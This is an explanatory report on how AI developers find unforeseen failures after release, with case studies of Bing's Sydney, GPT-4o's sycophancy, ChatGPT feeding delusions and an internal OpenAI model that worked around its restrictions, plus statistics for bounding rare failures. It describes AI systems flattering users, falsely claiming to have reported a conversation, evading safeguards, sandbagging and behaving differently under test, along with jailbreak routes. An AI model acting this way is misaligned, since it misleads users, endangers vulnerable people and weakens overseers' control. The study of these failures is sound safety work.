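# Finding unanticipated risks in deployed AI systems: prize challenges, user feedback and monitoring after release

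## What is an unknown unknown in a deployed AI system?

An *unknown unknown* is a risk or failure that the people responsible for a system have not thought of, so they do not test for it. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from a vast body of text to write replies to what people type, and the newer ones also write software, browse the web and operate other programs. Before a company releases a new model, its staff test it for dangers they have already identified, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Sometimes the model later fails in a way that nobody had identified. Developers and outsiders look for these failures by offering prizes, collecting complaints, taking reports from researchers and searching stored conversations. Anthropic, for example, searches conversations with Clio, a tool that groups its users' chats by topic.

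### Testing against a list

A developer's *risk list* is the set of dangers it has named and tests for. These lists are short. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that nine track two to four areas. The usual ones are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over an AI system, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

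For each entry the developer runs a *pre-release evaluation*. Staff give the model tasks related to the danger, score its work and compare the score with a threshold. If the score is over the threshold, they add safeguards or hold back the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, gives a current example. Astra reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI labels Critical, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and closer monitoring. Its staff also tested Astra against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into doing what it should refuse, and looked for *misalignment*, behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended, such as deceiving the user.

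Only some of these checks can stop a release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could do so focused mostly on malicious users. The company also measured hallucination and deception, but used the results mainly to track progress.

A list of risks omits those its writers did not imagine. The usual remedy is *red teaming*, in which people probe a model as an adversary would. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of running it. In structured testing, the company may give testers particular areas and threats to examine and a format for their findings. In *open-ended red teaming*, testers get loose instructions and explore as they choose. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines the open-ended kind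 as testing that is not confined to categories fixed beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues put the discovery of novel risks first among their four aims for outside testers. Their example is GPT-4o's speech feature, which sometimes unintentionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice.

Even an open search starts from what the company already suspects. OpenAI's staff generally choose the first areas to test and recruit testers to suit them, although the testers may then widen the scope. A testing campaign also covers only one version of a model, and companies change their models often.

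### What changes in deployment

*Deployment* is the use of a model by real people or in real work, whether the public has access or only the developer's own staff. A language model accepts any text, so no test plan can cover everything users will type. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that some behaviours appear only in response to particular inputs, so a developer may release a model without knowing about them. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. The game's makers had tuned the model for role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which gave them indirect access to GPT-3's full range of abilities.

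*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons why tests miss problems. Putting a harmful request in the past tense can get round a model's safety training. In one experiment the report cites, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. This *evaluation awareness* can change how they behave, so a good test result may not hold in real use.

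People also change how they use a system. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that users had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

### Known and unknown, four ways

People in American weapons procurement had talked of "unknown unknowns" since the 1960s, but the phrase became famous in February 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, used it at a briefing about Iraq. It had reached AI companies by December 2023, when OpenAI's Aleksander Mądry told a US Senate forum about a workstream on risks "we might not yet realize we should be tracking" (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023).

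*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them, meaning they have evidence about how the failure happens. It then sorts 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models, by the kind of risk each one covers.

| Kind of risk | Aware of it? | Understand it? | AI example | Benchmarks (of 210) |
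|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Yes | Yes | Toxic text in reply to prompts that are known to produce it | 170 |
| Known unknown | Yes | No | Whether OpenAI's unreleased Astra had critical hacking ability, as of early August 2026 | 33 |
| Unknown known | No | Yes | Flattery of users by GPT-4o in April 2025, which OpenAI staff had discussed but no release test measured | 5 |
| Unknown unknown | No | No | GPT-4o's imitation of the user's voice, before testers came across it | 2 |

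The counts come from hand coding, and Yu and colleagues treat them as indicative. With counts of 170 and 2, a clear imbalance would remain even if many items were miscoded.

A risk can move quickly from one row to another. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. The company had identified the risk but did not yet know whether Astra had that ability. By 3 September it had the answer and published it.

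An "unknown known" is knowledge that exists somewhere but that the people who run the tests do not use. For instance, machine-learning researchers have long studied how models get worse on data unlike their training data, but Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks rarely use this work. Another example is OpenAI's trouble with *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI later explained that staff had discussed the risk for some time, that its guidelines discouraged the behaviour, and that it had research under way on emotional reliance. The release process still had no test for sycophancy. In the table, "not aware" therefore describes the release process and not every employee.

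### Unknown to whom?

Yu and colleagues themselves use sycophancy as an example of an unknown unknown, referring to 2022 work in which Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found the behaviour with tests written by language models. Both labels are right, because sycophancy surprised one laboratory in 2022 but was a familiar research topic three years later, when another laboratory had no release test for it. Whether a failure is unknown depends on whose knowledge is meant, and at what time. From here on, a failure counts as an unknown unknown if the people responsible for the system had not thought of it when it was found.

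Other people may well know about a risk before the developers do. AI Dungeon players knew what the game's model could do from using it. Professionals also notice things that automatic checks miss. When Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, they had a language model grade the replies and compared 30 of its grades with an expert's. The grades matched exactly in 77% of cases, and most of the disagreements arose where the expert read a meaning behind the literal words. The sample is small, but a clinician could plausibly recognise at once a failure that a developer's grading system had missed.

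Outsiders can rarely check what a developer knew. Bengio and colleagues note that companies learn of safety problems during development and internal testing, and do not disclose much of this information. If a company says it did not foresee a problem, usually only the company has the records that would show whether that is true.

A company can also consider a danger and leave it off its list. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers research on their likelihood immature. If a Cohere model did copy itself to another computer, the failure would not be an unknown unknown, because Cohere had already considered that risk.

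### Three grades of novelty

The biggest surprise is a new category of harm that the list doesn't include. Yu and colleagues point to LLMArena, a benchmark in which several AI agents interact, and to herding, a behaviour that arises only when agents respond to one another. A list of things that a single model might tell a single user has no category for herding.

A new route to a harm the developer has already listed is a smaller surprise. Help with biological weapons is on most lists, and developers might reasonably test for it by checking what a model learned in training. Campos and colleagues observe that once a model can read very long documents, it can pick up the dangerous knowledge from material that the user supplies, so the developer has to redo the risk assessment. Similarly, testers got past the defences against sexual images in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E by using what Ahmad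 and colleagues call visual synonyms, which are descriptions of things that look like what the filter forbids.

The smallest is a listed failure at an unexpected rate. The models tuned for warmth are a case in point: false statements are a familiar fault, and the surprise lay in how many more of them there were. Rates in use also differ from rates in tests because users do not ask for things in the proportions that test authors choose. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

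exposure per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. In tests, the model refused the two kinds of requests at similar rates, 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violent or extremist content. In WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots, sexual content made up 5.93% of queries and violent or extremist content 0.79%. The formula gives about 12 exposures per thousand queries for sexual content (0.194 × 0.0593) and about 1 per thousand for violent or extremist content (0.152 × 0.0079), a nearly tenfold difference. These figures are rough because WildChat's users are not a representative sample of everyone and their requests differ from the ones in the test.

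The term *novel failure* is best kept for kinds of failure that were missing from both the list and the tests. A listed failure that occurs at a surprising rate is therefore not novel, strictly speaking, but it gets its own grade because the test scores did not indicate that rate and the harm can be just as large.

A warning that someone raised and someone else overruled is a separate case. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI has since said this was the wrong decision. The warning was vague, since some testers were more concerned with tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a wider search would not necessarily have changed the outcome, because the company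 already had a sign of trouble and gave it less weight than the evaluations and user data.

### Why the finds are hard to count

Anyone who pays for a search will want to know how many of the unknowns it found, but nobody knows the total because there is no complete list to check against. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the problem using two sets: K_relevant, the behaviours and capabilities that matter in the settings under study, and K_assessed, those that testing has adequately characterised. Subtracting K_assessed from K_relevant leaves "a conceptual remainder, not a measurable inventory". Nobody can list the unknown unknowns in this remainder, because anyone who listed one would already have thought of it. The remainder also includes known dangers that are undertested, so even a good estimate of its size would overstate the number of unknown unknowns.

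The number of finds is also hard to interpret, because whether a find counts as new depends on how finely the list of known risks is divided. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's policy splits the dangers of autonomous AI into several entries, including *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If testers caught a model sandbagging, it would be a listed failure for OpenAI, a new route to a listed harm for a company whose list says only "loss of control", and a new category for a company with no such heading. GPT-4o's voice imitation is also hard to classify. Ahmad and colleagues present it as a novel risk, but they also relate it to fraud and impersonation, which were already familiar concerns in 2024.

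There is also no natural unit for counting discoveries. Yu and colleagues cite an analysis of prompts that all carried the label "violent wrongdoing" but fell into distinct clusters, including operational planning and role-play in stories. Someone using a search method that reports clusters could count the same data as one discovery or several.

Ahmad and colleagues write that after a red-teaming campaign, staff work out whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. This would be a sensible time to record whether the find was new, but the company both writes the list it checks finds against and makes the decision, so broad headings would lower the count of new finds and narrow ones would raise it. Some new finds are not harmful in themselves. For example, testers discovered that GPT-4 could read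 and write Base64, a common way of encoding data as plain characters, and OpenAI followed up by testing whether one model could encrypt a text for another to decrypt.

Order also matters, because once a company adds a failure to its list, the next method to find it gets no credit. To compare two methods fairly, evaluators would have to freeze the list on a given day, run both methods against the same model, and have the same people judge the results without knowing which method produced them.

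## Which failures came to light only in use, and who noticed them first?

Forum posts, employee interviews and the companies' own explanations together show much of who noticed what, and in what order, for four failures since 2022.

### Bing's chatbot, February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to a limited group of users of its Bing search engine. Within days, the chatbot's replies in long conversations included threats and a declaration of love to the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

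A user in India appears to have come across the new Bing's failures before American users did. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India, codenamed Sydney, since late 2020. In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) describes a post that Deepa Gupta made on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that Sydney had used the insult quoted in the title and, when Gupta threatened to report it, had replied that no one would listen. Mollman could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, but it resembles what American users saw in February 2023, and Microsoft has confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

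A customer service representative on the forum asked whether the post concerned "a Bing issue". Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, found another user there who wanted the bot removed or completely fixed. After the launch, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but he later conceded that the team had missed some cases. An outsider, Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to Gupta's thread nearly three months after Gupta wrote it.

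Microsoft may have had a second warning. According to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, OpenAI urged Microsoft in early 2023 to slow down adding AI to Bing, because an inadequately trained version could give users strange replies. Microsoft declined to comment.

Users' ratings of the new Bing chatbot gave little sign of trouble. *The new Bing & Edge* (2023), Microsoft's post about the first week, reported that 71% of ratings of the AI answers were a thumbs-up. It also reported that chats of 15 or more questions could bring out a tone Microsoft had not intended, and that people were using the chatbot for social entertainment, which the company had not fully foreseen. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per chat and 50 per day. A second *The new Bing & Edge*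 post reported that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Even if all of these chats had gone badly, they would have lowered an average score that counted each chat once by at most about one percentage point.

Microsoft already knew that chatbots could produce offensive output. In 2016 it had withdrawn Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day because of racist messages. Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for overlooking a few forum posts, but not for forgetting that chatbots go wrong when users provoke them. Microsoft seems to have overlooked long conversations, which were a new way for this known harm to arise.

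### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before its April 2025 update but had no release test for it. The way OpenAI trained the update made the model much more flattering.

After a model's initial training, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of good replies and then applies *reinforcement learning*. The model writes replies to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals concern accuracy or safety, and others concern what users like. Each has a weight. With two signals, a simplified version is:

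total reward = w₁ × primary signal + w₂ × predicted user rating

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict which button a user would press. As an invented example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the predicted rating, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and the predicted rating 0.1, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.45. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.62, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

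OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI also used thumbs ratings to test the model before release. It ran an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users got the new version and the company compared their reactions, including thumbs ratings, with everyone else's. The test was a poor check because the model had been trained to please the people who click those buttons. A later section discusses this weakness of user ratings.

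*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety. A version called HH internally did best in the A/B test, where its users were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

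That account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if staff discussed the behaviour on Slack but nobody raised it as a formal objection when the company was deciding on the release. Either way, some staff had noticed the behaviour before the company decided to go ahead with the release.

Lambert is more sympathetic to that choice. Models that feel slightly wrong are common in AI development, and OpenAI had, by his estimate, hundreds of other signals, most of them positive. Stopping a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would also block some harmless models. But OpenAI had no measurement of what made the testers uneasy, so good scores on other measures were weak evidence that the testers were wrong.

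OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained about absurd praise. When one jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was considered less sycophantic but still had the fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

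Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems, including those of personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training on feedback. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, so this failure belongs to the lowest grade of novelty, a known failure at an unexpected rate.

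### Users drawn into delusions, 2025

OpenAI took much longer to recognise a more serious problem with the flattery. Over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, some people came to believe they had made world-changing discoveries or could talk to spirits.

OpenAI employees had worried about vulnerable users since 2020. At the time, the company's models powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and some Replika users said they depended on their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's technology answered people in distress and found some replies disturbing. Staff argued over whether Replika's use was too risky, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

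In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the company's first study of emotional attachment to ChatGPT. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The researchers had suspected that the new humanlike voice feature played a role, but it made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a correlation, and lonely or unwell people may use ChatGPT more.

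The first signs of the delusions reached OpenAI in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that the emails had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, not yet for psychological distress, so they could not see how widespread such distress was.

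One user's attempts to report the problem are documented in detail. Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours in a conversation with ChatGPT, which encouraged him to believe that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the whole exchange.

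Brooks first asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. It replied that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, but it had no ability to do so. The reply was so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team "to formally report a deeply troubling experience". *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that he described severe psychological harm, offered the full transcripts and warned that other people might not escape in time. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it stored. Brooks asked for the safety or legal team. The next message explained in general terms that chatbots make mistakes and advised clicking thumbs-down on a bad answer. Adler also found that OpenAI had *classifiers*,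 programs that sort text into categories, which could detect ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks. Nobody had connected their output to a process for acting on it.

By June, OpenAI understood the problem well enough for Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, to give staff a presentation on protecting vulnerable users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a sharp rise in reports outside the company that summer, as journalists documented many cases. Other people complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, some because they could not reach anyone at OpenAI. In one complaint, described in Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation*, ChatGPT was reportedly advising a man not to take medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

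Landymore, in *Delusional Thinking*, reported that OpenAI gave the press the same prepared response for more than a month. Then, on 4 August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Later that month, after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Microsoft had noticed problems in long chats two and a half years earlier.

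OpenAI published the first measurements on 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). About 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. NPR (2026) noted that the first figure could represent some 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

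These figures are uncertain because rare events are hard to count accurately. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, a test that was right 99% of the time would find 99 of the 100 who were ill and wrongly flag about 10,000 who were healthy. The estimate also includes everyone who shows signs, whatever the cause. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that with 122 million daily users, some people would by coincidence have a first psychotic episode around the time they started using ChatGPT, though it accepts that the flattery is a real problem. Transcripts like Brooks's are better evidence that a chatbot can feed a delusion, but they cannot show how often it happens. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations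 with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died.

In response, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests around cases that existing models handled poorly, so the older model was bound to score badly and the gap is a poor guide to ordinary chats. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired replies on challenging mental health conversations. Across all the areas they reviewed, the clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

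Of the four cases, this is the most plausible new category of harm. OpenAI already tested for suicide and self-harm, but its standard checks did not cover delusions, and Kwon's remark suggests real surprise. The surprise was only partial. Staff had foreseen harm to vulnerable users and knew that models flatter people, but they had apparently not connected the two.

### A long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026

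The next failure appeared inside OpenAI, before the public had access. The company had designed an internal model to work without supervision for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model sometimes looked for ways around its restrictions instead of stopping and going back to the user. OpenAI announced in about May 2026 that the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry.

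OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes these as novel failures that its existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, and tests designed for short tasks were too short to reveal this persistence. The company's safeguards also tended to judge one action at a time, so each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

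OpenAI credits the discovery to limited, monitored access but does not say whether an automatic monitor or a member of staff raised the first alarm. Despite the monitoring, the result of one unauthorised action became public, and outsiders began using it before OpenAI closed the submission.

OpenAI then paused access and wrote new tests to provoke the failures its engineers had seen. They tried to match the kinds of task and the length of sessions in real use. They had also found that the model got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, so they trained it to retain them. OpenAI reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That is a useful check, since a model can learn to pass a particular test without behaving better elsewhere.

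Engineers also built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. To test it, they replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity, though it gave no counts. A replay does not always produce the same behaviour, because the model's output varies and the engineers could not recreate every setting exactly. The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

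Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on the blog *thezvi*, praised OpenAI for the pause and the candid account, but disputed that the behaviour was unexpected. People who study AI risk have long predicted that a system pursuing a goal would override its instructions to reach that goal. Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had not explained why its earlier safeguards caught the problem only afterwards, or how the new ones would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The objection applies most strongly to the new tests, which were based on failures that had already happened. A monitor that assesses where a whole session is heading depends less on a list of past incidents, though it still has to recognise a bad outcome.

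Most risk lists already cover loss of control, but this failure was a new way for it to happen, which longer working time made possible.

### Would more searching have helped?

In two of the cases, the company already had the warning it needed. Microsoft lacked someone who would understand a complaint and pass it on. Even if it had recruited many more testers in India, their complaints might have ended up on the same forum, with the same representative. At OpenAI, the team that disliked HH had already given its warning, but the company had no rule that gave testers' judgement some weight against the metrics.

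OpenAI had the conversations on its servers, and searching them for distress in March could have shown the scale of the delusions months earlier. But Brooks's messages described the problem plainly, and support staff replied with advice about settings. In 2026 the search largely worked. Limited access gave OpenAI a chance to see the failure, and the company acted on it.

Hindsight makes the early warnings look clearer than they were, because journalists go back to the memo that predicted a disaster and have little reason to look for memos that predicted disasters that never happened. Somebody also noticed and publicized all four of these cases, so they cannot show how many failures went unnoticed or how many a company fixed quietly.

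| | Bing's chatbot | GPT-4o update | Delusions | Long-running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Was it on a list?** | Offensive output was a known danger | Yes, in OpenAI's behaviour guidelines | Only related harms, such as suicide and self-harm | Loss of control is a usual entry |
| **Did a test exist?** | None known for hostility in long chats | Not in the release process | Not in the standard checks | Yes, but for shorter tasks |
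| **Who noticed first?** | A user in India, November 2022 | OpenAI's tone team, before release | Users, March 2025 | OpenAI, during internal use |
| **Through which channel?** | Public support forum | Hands-on testing and Slack | Emails to executives | Monitoring of limited access |
| **How long did the response take?** | 12 weeks from the complaint, 10 days from launch | Overruled before release; withdrawal began 3 days after rollout | About 5 months to a public admission, 7 to new standard tests | Dates of discovery and pause not published |
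| **What changed?** | Limits on the length of chats | Sycophancy tests; behaviour can block a launch | New mental health tests and a safer default model | Tests from incidents; whole-session monitor |
| **How new was it?** | New route to a known harm | Known failure at an unexpected rate | New category, partly foreseen | New route to a listed harm |

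## How much can be inferred about failures that have not been seen?

Doctors, ecologists and software testers all have to reason about things they have not yet seen, such as a side effect that no patient in a trial had, or a beetle that no expedition has caught. Some of their methods put an upper limit on how common a failure is likely to be when a test has found no examples of it. Others estimate how many kinds of failure are still undiscovered. AI developers can use both, though their data often don't meet the methods' assumptions.

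### When a test finds nothing

Suppose a developer gives a model n prompts and none of the replies is harmful. If every reply has the same chance p of being harmful, and the replies are independent of one another, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A high failure rate would make a clean result very unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set the chance to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

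−np ≈ −3, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note for doctors, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to every surgeon. After 100 operations without a particular complication, a surgeon can rule out only rates above about 3%.

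AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and 3/520 is about 0.6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact bound as 0.57%, or one in 174.

The bound is a cautious limit, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such limits can mislead when people use them in later calculations. For instance, if one model passes 100 prompts and another passes 10,000, their bounds are 3% and 0.03%. A buyer might conclude that the first model is a hundred times more dangerous, when it was only tested on fewer prompts.

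Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the test result with a *prior*, a statement of what people believed before the test. A common kind of prior treats those beliefs as if they were past data of *a* failures in *t* trials, which makes the expected failure rate after *n* clean trials *a*/(*t* + *n*). After 520 clean prompts, a prior of 1 failure in 2 trials gives 0.19%, and a prior of half a failure in 1 trial gives 0.10%. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but they give different estimates, so Winkler and colleagues prefer priors based on real information. An AI developer might have evidence from an earlier model worth 1 failure in 1,000 trials, which would lower the estimate to about 0.07%. The estimate would then depend on how closely the new model resembles the old one.

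Large numbers of users make even tiny rates matter. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a random sample of 1 million contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

The developer would have a more than 90% chance of seeing no failures. Yet at 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one example, the developer would have to check about 30 million conversations and recognise the failure on sight.

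The trials in real tests are rarely independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one safely will probably handle the others too. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how closely results within a template agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate from roughly 0.6% to 2%.

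The measured failure rate also depends on what a developer counts. Anthropic sampled five replies from Claude 2, an early model, to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one reply more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that this gives a failure rate per prompt, whereas users receive individual replies. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate per reply because Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

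The bound applies only to the kinds of prompts tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks might still resemble real attackers' prompts, but Kaur could not check this because there was no large public collection of such prompts. Results on these benchmarks therefore do not limit how often a system might fail in ordinary use. Likewise, finding no failures in short exchanges would not have assured Microsoft that Bing's chatbot would behave well in long ones.

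### How far a clean result should shift the odds

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: that its failure rate is p_u, which is too high, or p_s, which is acceptable. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second:

Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Multiplying the old odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds, so a Λ of 1 leaves them unchanged. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77 after 520 prompts without a failure. Someone who thought the hypotheses equally likely should then lower the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%.

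To bring the ratio down to a target τ, the developer needs about

n ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)]

clean prompts, where r is p_s divided by p_u. With r = 0.5, Kaur's exact figures are:

| Effect on the odds that the model is unsafe | p_u = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut tenfold (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
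| Cut a hundredfold (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench is long enough to cut the odds tenfold if the suspected rate is 1 in 100, but too short even to halve them if it is 1 in 1,000. The right target depends on what is at stake. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs to meet the target in the bottom row.

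Any budget therefore has an *evidential ceiling*, Kaur's term for the most that one result can shift the odds. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest failure rate at which a benchmark of at most N prompts can reach the target:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

With 100,000 prompts, p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000, even if the aim is only to halve the odds. For rarer failures, Kaur advises the field to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur chose the figure of 100,000, and a developer with automated tests might run far more prompts. But even 10 million prompts would lower p_min only to 1.4 in 10 million, which is still higher than the rate of the once-in-10-million failure described above.

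For more common types of failure, finding none can be strong evidence. In a test of 520 prompts, finding none is stronger evidence than observing one failure whenever the suspected rate is above about 1 in 750, because at such rates some failures should have appeared. At a suspected rate of 1 in 100,000, by Kaur's measure, one observed failure provides 266 times as much evidence as finding none.

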